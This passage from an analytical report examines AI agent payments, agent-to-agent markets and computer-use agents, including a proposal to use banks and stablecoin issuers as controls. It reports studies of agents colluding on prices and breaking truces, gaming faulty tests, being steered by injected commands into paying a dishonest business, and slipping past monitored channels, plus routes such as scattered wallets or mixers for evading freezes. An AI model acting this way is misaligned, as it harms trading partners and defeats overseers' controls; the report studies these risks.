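There was also little to buy. Coinbase's catalogue contained 25,163 offers on Base, but these had only 811 different payment recipients, and only 249 of those had ever earned $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted 910 of the sellers' servers, barely half still replied with a request for payment. A successor that received a funded x402 wallet in June would have been able to make payments but would have had few listed services to spend the money on. There would quickly be more to buy if Mastercard's version brought ordinary shops to the protocol.

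In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in about two weeks, without a person approving each one. These fake payments are good evidence of the system's capacity, though not of demand for it. A more capable agent could use that capacity without waiting for anyone to expand the system.

The totals also can't show what a better model would change, because neither study records which model was behind a payment. Hodge reports that the number of agents using x402 peaked in mid-2026 and then fell, while models kept improving. This is mild evidence that better models don't automatically lead to more spending. Both studies also leave out delegated card payments, which don't appear on a public blockchain.

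Hodge puts agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is trivial for a payment system. But total spending is a poor measure of risk, because a harmful task may need only one cheap purchase, such as the phone number that Claude Mythos 5 could not pay for in the PyPI incident.

### Denton's case for payments as a control

Payment systems might also make powerful agents easier to control. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, argues this on its staff blog, where authors give their own views. He starts from the idea of a chokepoint, an intermediary that can observe or block a lot of activity because so much passes through it. Banks and card networks already act as chokepoints when they enforce sanctions or rules against money laundering. He argues that these controls don't have to be perfect, as long as they make unwanted conduct difficult enough.

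Denton calls his proposal "reversible unhobbling". The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes made after training that make a model much more useful, such as giving it tools. Access to money is one such change, and a bank can withdraw it. Denton suggests registering wallets that agents control, capping the agents' spending, flagging unusual payments, and preparing to cut agents off in high-risk situations. People's own accounts would keep working.

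This would address the problem of successors directly. For example, a regulator could require a new model to start with a low cap and raise the cap after a few months without trouble. The infrastructure would then hold back a stronger agent, which is the opposite of what the overhang argument implies.

The proposal works best for delegated payments, where a bank or network already checks each transaction, but the bank still has to know that an agent is paying. Under AP2, a transaction may carry a signal that an agent was involved, but the journalist's egg order probably looked to his bank like any other grocery order. A rule that applied only to declared agents could also encourage operators not to declare them.

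Denton argues that exchanges remain chokepoints even when agents use cryptocurrency, because agents still have to convert it to ordinary money to do most things that matter. He also expects decentralised networks to concentrate over time around a few important companies, including stablecoin issuers.

### Who can stop a USDC payment

So far, Denton's second reply fits x402 well. Hodge finds that 99.6 percent of x402 payments by value settled in USDC. Marino and Juels note that stablecoin contracts allow the issuer to block an address and freeze or confiscate its funds. A single company, Circle, issues USDC and could therefore block nearly any wallet that agents now use for x402.

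| Who | What they can do | How an agent might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Freeze the USDC at an address | Use other addresses or another asset |
| Facilitator | Decline to relay a payment | Find another facilitator |
| Company that keeps the wallet's keys | Decline to sign | Use a wallet whose keys the agent holds |
| Seller | Decline to serve an address | Use a new address or another seller |
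| Exchange | Block conversion to ordinary money | Spend the stablecoins directly or use a laxer exchange |

Facilitators may be a weaker chokepoint than they look because users can replace them. Ling and colleagues found 30 on the public lists, and more than 5,500 addresses had relayed the same type of transfer at some point, which suggests that relaying is not hard. Still, the largest facilitator carried 63.54 percent of the payments on Base and seems able to influence the rest of the system. When it began charging for each settlement on January 1, 2026, the number of payments fell sharply, although some of the fake campaigns shut down around the same time and may explain part of the fall.

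Circle's power to freeze USDC is harder to avoid because it is part of the currency, and an agent that changes facilitators still holds USDC. The main weakness is that Circle has to identify the right address in time, since a freeze doesn't recover money the agent has already spent. An agent can make this harder by spreading its money over hundreds of wallets, as lnpay's operator did. Ling and colleagues linked all 337 of those wallets because they shared a source of funds, and Circle could have done the same and frozen them all. A more careful operator would fund each wallet separately, so this method would catch weak agents more reliably than strong ones.

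Marino and Juels point out that money launderers still use stablecoins widely, which suggests that freezing has limits as a control. It may still deter some criminals, but a count of the remaining launderers would not show this.

### If agents move to other assets

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them at an address. An agent that paid in ether from its own wallet would not depend on Circle and could pay without x402's facilitators. The remaining points of control would be the seller, the exchanges and any company that keeps the wallet's keys. Agents can also use mixers, which combine many people's funds to hide where the money came from, or stablecoins whose issuers check customers less strictly.

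Sellers are the main obstacle to such a move. Nearly every merchant in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC, so an agent with only ether would have to exchange it first or find a seller who accepts it. An agent that wants to rent computers from a large cloud company would probably need ordinary money, and therefore a bank. Exchanges matter less to an agent that both earns and spends in cryptocurrency, but few agents can do this while so little is sold for it.

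Denton's argument is therefore fairly strong for now, but it depends on sellers continuing to prefer USDC. They prefer it because it is convenient, and Circle's control over payments is a side effect. If Circle froze agents' wallets often or by mistake, some honest users would have a reason to ask sellers to accept an alternative, and the agents that Circle most wanted to stop could use it too.

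## Markets in which agents trade with agents

In an agent-to-agent market, AI agents on both sides find trading partners and agree on terms for the people or firms they represent. A payment card or wallet that lets an agent buy from a shop would work just as well if another agent ran the shop. If one side replaces its agent with a stronger one that bargains better, the other side can end up worse off.

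### What counts as an agent-to-agent market

In the order for roses through Google's shopping protocol, the florist's server only looked up a price and applied a fixed discount, so the order was not a trade between agents. If the florist had used an agent that could offer a lower price for a larger order, two agents would have been negotiating. A market needs several buyers and sellers, so that agents can compare offers and one seller's price affects another's sales. It has no human participants if the agents also close deals without asking anyone, although people or firms still own the money and the goods.

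*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that such markets could help customers because agents can converse with little effort. A restaurant's website may not list every combination the kitchen can make. A person would have to phone and ask, but an agent could ask dozens of restaurants.

Companies rarely connect their agents in this way yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report to the Australian government, drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. It found that, as of mid-2026, most agents either helped staff inside one organisation or dealt with customers in tightly limited roles. Consumers were starting to use their own agents to access companies' services, so the first large agent-to-agent markets may begin with consumers' agents.

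### From discovery to dispute

A trade between agents has five steps, and the existing standards cover them unevenly.

| Step | What has to happen | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The buyer's agent finds suitable sellers | Partial: UCP describes a shop's offers, and ERC-8004 proposes a registry of agents |
| Negotiation | The agents settle the price and terms | A2A carries the messages but sets no rules for bargaining |
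| Commitment | Both sides accept a particular deal | AP2's signed mandates, or an x402 payment for an immediate purchase |
| Delivery | The seller provides what it promised | x402 can return digital goods in the same exchange; physical goods travel as usual |
| Dispute | Someone decides who is right | Card companies' existing procedures, but no common one for agents |

Most experiments also concentrate on the early steps of a trade. In the marketplace that Bansal and colleagues built, agents can take five actions: search, send messages, receive messages, propose an order and pay. Developers could add refunds and reviews, but in the published version a trade ends with the payment.

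### A simulated restaurant market

Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents and chose an offer. The customer gained the value of the meal minus its price, but a meal that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the customer lost the price paid.

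When given the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Lengthening the list of results from 3 to 100 also reduced customers' total gains, by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as any advantage in quality. A customer loses little by taking the first acceptable offer if the offers are similar, but this habit gives restaurants more reason to buy faster servers than to improve the food. These models are all more than a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents.

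### Real goods and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents bargained for a week on the company's messaging system, with no human approval of any deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees met to hand over the goods.

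Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one counted. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The goods, the owners and their instructions stayed the same, so the model was almost the only thing that changed.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and bought for $2.45 less. Each gap was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals. But participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the goods and prices that Haiku got them.

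The participants were colleagues trading things they wanted to get rid of, which probably made them easy to please. A firm that lost an eighth on every purchase might notice the loss in its accounts, but a household with one agent and nothing to compare it with might miss it.

### Price wars and fake sellers

Competition between agents can also bankrupt most of them. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms run by agents sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each unit cost the seller $1, and a firm that ran out of cash left the market for good. When customers compared three sellers at a time, 87 percent of the firms that used Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, mostly because they undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. The surviving firm then charged more than three times its cost. With GPT-5.4, 67 percent went bankrupt, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 none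 did. Each figure comes from only three runs.

When customers could compare all five sellers, at least 65 percent of sellers failed with every model, even if all five were told to keep prices above cost. Easy comparison usually protects customers, but here it drove most sellers out of business.

In a separate simulation of fraud, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest agent controlled several of the sellers. It advertised poor cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings of one seller fell too low, it dropped that identity and opened another with a fresh reputation. With three fake sellers, the fraud took less than 5 percent of revenue. With nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, and buyers made fewer purchases of any kind. The tactic depends on new identities being easy to create, so some form of registration would make it harder.

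### Agents that fix prices

Agents can also agree not to compete. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, three buyers and three sellers traded over eight rounds and could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices.

The start-up Andon Labs runs a longer test, Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents operate rival vending machines for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, each agent in a July 2026 round knew that its rivals were AI systems but not which models. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards it. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two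 for GPT and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

When a cartel collapses, the sellers trust each other less, but customers get lower prices. A count of attempted cartels therefore overstates the harm if the cartels keep collapsing.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) warns that market outcomes, such as prices, are not enough to prove collusion or rule it out. The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a study in which the model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Messages in which sellers agree on a price are much better evidence, so it helps investigators if a marketplace keeps them. The survey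 also notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was an early example of many agents interacting outside a laboratory. Most of them ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. Clark's *Into the mist* described the site on February 1, 2026, a few days after it opened. Tens of thousands of agents were posting about security holes in OpenClaw, what the most popular posts had in common, and whether to treat Claude as a god. The site also had cryptocurrency scams.

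Moltbook showed that people would quickly release agents with broad access into a public space full of strangers, and that agents could fill such a space with conversation, though readers can't tell from a post how much of it the agent's owner dictated. One popular post discussed how it felt to switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5. If the post was accurate, an agent had kept its account through a change of model, which fits the inheritance premise of the overhang argument.

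It did not show a working market. Clark, who works at Anthropic, listed paid tasks and trade between agents among the things that might come next. Karten and colleagues call the step from social networks to marketplaces short, but trading, unlike posting, creates obligations. It requires payment, delivery and a way to respond when one side cheats.

### How cheating spreads

Participants in a market can usually see what has worked for others, for example through sales figures and reviews. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents respond to such information, but used programming tasks rather than trades. Each task included a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The rules prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly.

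Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a file of their teammates' earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Approval seems to explain part of the effect. Agents with no teammate to copy cheated in 30 of 68 cases once they had read that code passing the tests would be accepted. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to cheat, and disapproval did not stop the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

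The 94 percent figure comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Cheating also did not always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with fake reviews or hidden fees. If it does, other sellers may already have learned the trick from a dishonest listing that a marketplace approves and removes a day later. Vaid found that the timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent's warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends hidden checks before anything gets the label.

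### Trading faster than people can react

The best-known failure of a fast automated market is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. According to US regulators, a large fund's program was selling stock-index futures at a pace tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Share indexes fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Aldridge summarises later research as finding that the high-frequency firms amplified the crash but did not start it.

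Prices steadied after the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. From June 2010, US exchanges also paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. A system introduced from 2013 blocks trades outside a moving price range and pauses trading if it stays at the edge of that range.

The number of trades that occur before anyone can respond is simply

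trades before a response = trades per second × seconds to respond

The three cryptocurrency wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in two weeks averaged about 22 payments a second. At that rate, a person who took one minute to react would stop them after about 1,340 payments, and an automatic halt after five seconds would stop them after about 110. In a market of 1,000 agents that each closed a deal every ten seconds, 3,000 deals would close in that minute, since each deal takes two agents.

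Agents built on language models are much slower than trading programs because a negotiation can take several messages, but as a group they are fast because there are many of them. Aldridge cites a classic experiment in which traders that bid at random, but never at a loss, still produced an efficient market. That result depends on the traders' errors being independent. Many agents may run on the same model, and if thousands do, they may misread the same listing in the same way at the same time.

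Stock exchanges can halt trading because orders pass through them. A company that runs an agent marketplace could do the same, but no exchange can pause agents that trade directly with each other over open protocols.

Another approach is to remove the reward for speed. A batch auction does this by collecting all the orders that arrive in a short interval and handling them together. A marketplace could similarly hold restaurants' offers for 30 seconds and show them all to the customer's agent at once, so that the agent couldn't accept the first offer before seeing the others. The disadvantage, as Aldridge points out for financial markets, is that no new price can form between auctions.

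### Whether stronger agents make these markets more dangerous

Stronger agents should be harder to cheat, and some evidence suggests they are. Bansal and colleagues added fake awards, invented reviews or commands addressed to the customer's agent to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, while the commands often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business.

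But more capable models don't always trade better. Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated a 1962 experiment in which people traded an unnamed good (*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, 2026). The 11 buyers and 11 sellers each knew only their own limit price. In theory, they should have made six trades a round at $2. The human traders were close to this after five rounds.

| Traders | Trades in round five | Share of possible gains achieved |
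|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 67% |

GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents held out for better prices, often improving an offer by just one cent at a time, and many good trades never happened. Struski and colleagues did not design the study to test the effect of model size, but it offers another reason to be careful about inferring collusion from high prices, since agents can also miss the competitive price by trading poorly.

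Project Deal is the clearest evidence that a stronger agent gains at a weaker one's expense. The amounts were small, but the agents were under no pressure to exploit each other. Andon Labs did put agents under that pressure in its tests, and its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

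Collusion does not rise steadily with capability. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in an Arena run that Futurism covered in February 2026. In May, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but made less money. In June, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs suggests this may be partly because Fable 5 interacted with its rivals much more.

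Karten and colleagues also found that failures varied by model but not by size. They trained a model that is small by current standards (9 billion parameters) to keep markets stable and detect fraud, and it scored better on their combined measure than every leading model they tested. Developers can therefore train agents to behave well in markets, but a firm that chooses its agent by profit has little reason to ask for this.

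Stronger successors therefore make these markets more dangerous in some ways but not in others. They will probably lose less money to crude tricks. The danger is greatest while some people have a much better agent than others, and an existing market lets a new model use that advantage from its first day against everyone it trades with.

### Separating the agents' economy from the human one

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose limiting the damage by keeping agents' markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade, and describe such economies by how they arose and how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the economy outside and vice versa. Without a deliberate change, they expect a large and highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by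 accident. A flash crash there could then spread to the outside economy.

Giving agents their own currency could make the boundary less permeable. They could spend it freely among themselves, but converting it to ordinary money would involve rules and perhaps human oversight. An operator could let a newly installed model trade inside the sandbox while strictly limiting how much it converts. The currency could also make markets fairer. If every user's agent started with the same budget and bid for shared resources such as computing time, rich users could not use their wealth to outbid poor ones.

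Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, raise several difficulties themselves. A completely sealed economy would be useless, but any exchange with the outside can let a crisis through. No single company or government controls how permeable the whole system is. A firm that lets its agents trade freely may win customers from one that doesn't, so each firm has a reason to leave the boundary open. Equal budgets don't produce equal results if some agents bid more skilfully, and people without an agent may get nothing.

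A separate currency would be hard to introduce because agents that use x402 already pay almost entirely in a digital dollar, and sellers would need a reason to accept something less useful. It would also contain only financial harm, since an agent that buys stolen passwords with tokens nobody can convert still has the passwords.

A trial is easier to separate than a whole economy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that higher-risk sectors may need to test agents in a sealed market before letting them into an open one. Project Deal did this on a small scale. The runs that showed the gap between Opus and Haiku were copies in which no goods changed hands, so nobody lost money to the better agent.

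## Agents that use ordinary screens and websites

Tool protocols, agent payments and agent marketplaces give software its own way into a service. A computer-use agent doesn't need one, because it clicks and types on ordinary screens and websites as a person does. In principle, it can use any shop, bank or office program that its owner can. The most serious objection to the overhang argument is that if a successor can use every website made for people, dedicated infrastructure gives it no new abilities, and refusing to build that infrastructure protects very little.

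### The screenshot loop

Suppose an owner asks an agent to order roses from a florist whose site has no machine-readable checkout. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes a screenshot of the page.
2. The model reads the image together with the owner's request and decides what to do next, such as clicking at a certain point or typing an address.
3. The software around the model carries out the click or keystrokes.
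4. The agent takes another screenshot, and the model checks whether the page changed as expected. If a menu failed to open, the model can try again.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, write this loop as two formulas:

aₜ ~ π(· | q, hₜ)

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = S(sₜ, aₜ)

In the first formula, the model π picks an action a, given the task q and the history h of earlier screenshots and actions. In the second, the software S (here the florist's website) carries out the action and produces a new state s and a new screenshot o. Replacing the model changes only π. The second formula includes the click but not who made it, so the site works the same way for a weak agent, its successor and a human customer.

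The agent gets its access from the browser. If the owner is logged in to 20 sites, the agent can use all 20, with the full powers of each account. A logged-in browser usually has no limits like the scopes of an MCP token. A successor agent would inherit all of this access.

### Computer-use agents compared with people

Two years ago models struggled to click precisely, and developers often drew labels over buttons to help them. Models now do better than people on OSWorld, a widely used test of tasks in real desktop software, where the human score is 72.4 percent. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 56 combinations of model and settings on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both reached 91.6 percent. Partial credit raises those scores slightly, but Claude Fable 5's success rate on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026)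 was also above the human score, at 86.0 percent.

Longer tasks on less familiar devices are harder. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. People needed about 68 actions per task, compared with 15 on OSWorld. The agents worked only from screenshots, and a program checked the resulting files, shopping carts and calendars.

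| Test | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 72.4% | 91.6% |
| OS-Omni, average | 77.3% | 68.5% |
| OS-Omni, macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% |
| OS-Omni, iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the best average. All three leading models beat the human score on Linux, so particular devices account for much of the remaining gap. An agent can usually use a website from Linux.

Partial credit matters more on OSWorld 2.0. Its 108 professional tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026). Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent with partial credit but 41.7 percent when every part of the task had to be right. Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for that run. The lower figure is the better guide to harmful tasks that work only as a whole, since a fraud that fails at the last step usually earns nothing.

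These tests also leave out much of the difficulty of getting into a site. OSWorld 2.0 uses mock websites, and 60 percent of the OS-Omni tasks use applications the researchers built, including a bank and a shop. A live site may require a code sent to a phone, show a CAPTCHA or block the visitor. High scores therefore show that agents can operate a site once they are inside, which is not enough to support the objection.

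### The same tasks through a screen and an API

Even if agents can do a task through a screen, a dedicated channel could make each action cheaper or let an agent perform many more actions at once. Most direct comparisons of the two have measured only whether agents succeed.

Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same Gemini Flash models the same tasks and operations, once through a screen and once through an API. The tasks came from four research competitions.

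| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Find a place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a place by asking a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Mark moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

The scores differ by at most four points. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to do equally well through the screen or an API, but note that efficiency may differ. Their tasks are very different from paying a bill, and they built the software themselves, so both versions offered the same operations. Lù and colleagues pointed out that a real website's API typically allows far fewer actions than its pages do, so this comparison leaves out an advantage of using the screen.

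*MCPWorld* (2025), an older test on ordinary software, found such an advantage. Its agent completed 70.65 percent of tasks with the screen alone, 53.23 percent with MCP tools alone and 75.12 percent with both. But as tasks got more complex, success through the screen fell by 55 percent, compared with 23 percent for MCP tools. Running out of time accounted for 19 percent of failures with the screen alone and none with MCP alone. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) similarly found that adding MCP tools to screen control raised accuracy and reduced the number of steps for most models. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest, but one tool call can still replace a series of clicks.

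### What each action costs

Aggarwal and colleagues recorded the average cost of model calls per OSWorld task. Dividing that cost by the score gives a rough cost per success. For comparison, the last row assumes a person who earns $10 an hour and takes 112 seconds per task, the average time Shen and colleagues give for OSWorld.

| Who does the task | Cost per attempt | Score | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
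| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 1 cent | 61.8% | 1.6 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11 cents | 91.6% | 12 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 cents | 91.6% | 78 cents |
| Person | 31 cents | 72.4% | 43 cents |

The agents' costs exclude the computers they run on, and partial credit makes their successes look slightly cheaper than they are. Even so, the cheaper models have already removed most of the labour cost that once discouraged abuse of ordinary websites, and holding back agent infrastructure would not restore it. For example, the spammer described earlier, who earns 5 cents per message, could make a profit with GPT-5.6 Luna if posting took about as much work as an OSWorld task.

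Agents are also fast. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed", and the timings mostly support it. At its low setting, Astra averaged 90 seconds per OSWorld task. On OSWorld 2.0, it scored 75 percent in about 15 minutes per task, at a cost of $7.39. OpenAI's own result was 72.6 percent in about 40 minutes per task, with simulated delays. Both times are well below the 1.6 hours a person typically needs.

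Screens still impose a delay that better models can't easily remove. After each action, an agent typically waits 2 to 3 seconds for the next screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that cut the wait to less than 30 milliseconds, but this sometimes made the whole task slower because some screenshots arrived before the program had responded to the click. In one case, Astra opened a "Save As" window that didn't appear in the first screenshot, and Astra didn't request another for 5.8 seconds.

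A hypothetical example illustrates how much time a dedicated channel could save. Suppose the rose order takes 15 screen actions or three requests through Google's shopping protocol, and the model needs 3 seconds to decide on each action or request. If each screenshot takes another 2.5 seconds, ordering through the screen takes about 83 seconds. If the shop's server answers each request in half a second, ordering through the protocol takes 10.5 seconds and a fifth as many model calls. Few customers would care about the difference for one bouquet, but it could decide whether a business that places thousands of orders uses an agent at all.

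### How many actions at once

Anyone can run many copies of a computer-use agent. The number they need is

copies = tasks per second × seconds per task

Gemini 3.8 Flash averages 127 seconds per OSWorld task. The self-paying x402 wallets make 22 payments a second, and doing OSWorld tasks at that rate would take about 2,800 copies of the model, each with its own virtual computer. The model calls would cost roughly $8,700 an hour, while relaying the same number of x402 payments costs facilitators about $200 an hour. This comparison exaggerates the difference because a payment is a much smaller job than an OSWorld task, but using screens is clearly an expensive way to do simple things millions of times.

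A shop could restrict many copies of an agent with limits on each account, but a public service might not be able to turn them away. Stein warns that agents with browser or telephone tools could flood government websites or emergency lines designed for people, without any new payment system or protocol.

The objection is therefore stronger for harm that takes only a few successful actions, such as emptying one large account, than for abuse that is profitable only in bulk. In the first case, agents can already operate most of the screens involved, so the infrastructure adds little unless sign-up checks stop them.

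### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

Amazon has gone furthest in trying to keep outside agents off its site. Its main opponent is Perplexity, a search company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, as PPC Land reports it, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. That October, Kaba (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". Amazon sued in November and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

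On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) calls this the first federal appeals decision on how the US law against hacking applies to AI agents. The law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer depended heavily on the screenshot loop. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the customer, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

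The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On September 10 it rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. But the ruling covers only the temporary ban, and the case went back to the lower court. The ruling also might not protect an agent whose maker runs the browser on its own servers, because the maker's computers would then contact Amazon directly.

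Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service, and it now relies on these more than on hacking law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that data from its own servers contradicted. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse, which launched on September 8. Customers who sent Muse to the site got a message that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". That wording points to a weakness in using contract law, since the people most clearly bound by the contract are Amazon's own customers.

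TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Daodu's *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customers' accounts. Other companies may also block outside agents.

Amazon has both commercial and security reasons to keep agents out. It complains that they bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. Between August and October 2025, researchers found flaws in Comet that let attackers steal login details and other private data. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

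### How a lack of agent channels could hide agents

Refusing to build infrastructure for agents may avoid an overhang but push agents to where they are hardest to see. If shops won't build channels for agents, customers who want agents will use ones that work through the screen, and these look much like human customers. Neither the shop nor the customer's bank can tell which orders came from agents. Amazon's main complaint about Muse, that it doesn't identify itself while browsing, supports this argument.

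Using the screen also gives an agent broader access than it would need through a dedicated channel, where a florist, for example, could offer agents only a checkout. Meta requires the user to approve every purchase, but Daodu points out that this check happens inside Muse, so Amazon can't confirm it. Under AP2, by contrast, the shop and the payment companies can check the customer's signed conditions themselves.

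This is a good argument for building channels that identify agents and limit what they can do, but a weaker one for building everything companies now call agent infrastructure. For example, a seller learns little more about the buyer from an anonymous x402 payment than from a browser visit.

Websites can also sometimes detect agents that work through the screen. Amazon recognised Meta's Muse less than two weeks after its launch, even though Muse did not identify itself. A small florist probably couldn't have done the same, and a custom-built agent with a handful of users would be harder to recognise than a widely used Meta product.

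### Whether agents would use a monitored channel

An agent's maker has little reason to identify the agent if doing so gets it blocked. Let *b* be the chance that a site blocks an agent that identifies itself, and *d* the chance that it detects and blocks one that doesn't. If there is no other penalty, the agent gets in more often by hiding whenever

b > d

At Amazon, *b* is probably close to 1 for agents the company hasn't approved, so hiding is better unless detection is almost perfect. At a shop that welcomes agents through Google's protocol, *b* is close to 0 and the agent gains nothing by hiding. The monitored route may also be faster and cheaper, as in the rose example, which would give honest operators good reason to choose it, but only at shops that allow their agents.

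A model with several routes available may not keep to the monitored one, even if it isn't trying to avoid monitoring. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with typed commands on one programming task. The agents used only the MCP tools they had been given in just 6 of 21 runs, and the study concludes that agents cannot be relied on to use the interface they are assigned. One task is weak evidence about agents in general, and the study did not test whether agents try to avoid monitoring. But the result is a problem for any company that relies on an MCP gateway to log everything. The most successful setup in *MCPWorld* combined the screen with MCP tools, so operators have a reason to leave both available.

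A company that wants complete records can remove its agent's browser and command line, though the agent will then be unable to do some tasks. A shop with a public website has no control over what software its visitors use, so an agent that intends to defraud the shop can ignore the monitored channel as long as the ordinary pages work.

The channel could still help the shop find such agents. Suppose 1,000 agents visit through the ordinary pages and 10 of them are fraudulent. If 900 of the honest ones move to a monitored channel, the fraudulent share of the remaining agents rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The shop can then justify stricter checks on visitors that behave like software, because those checks inconvenience far fewer honest agents. They may still inconvenience people, including disabled customers whose software makes them look automated.

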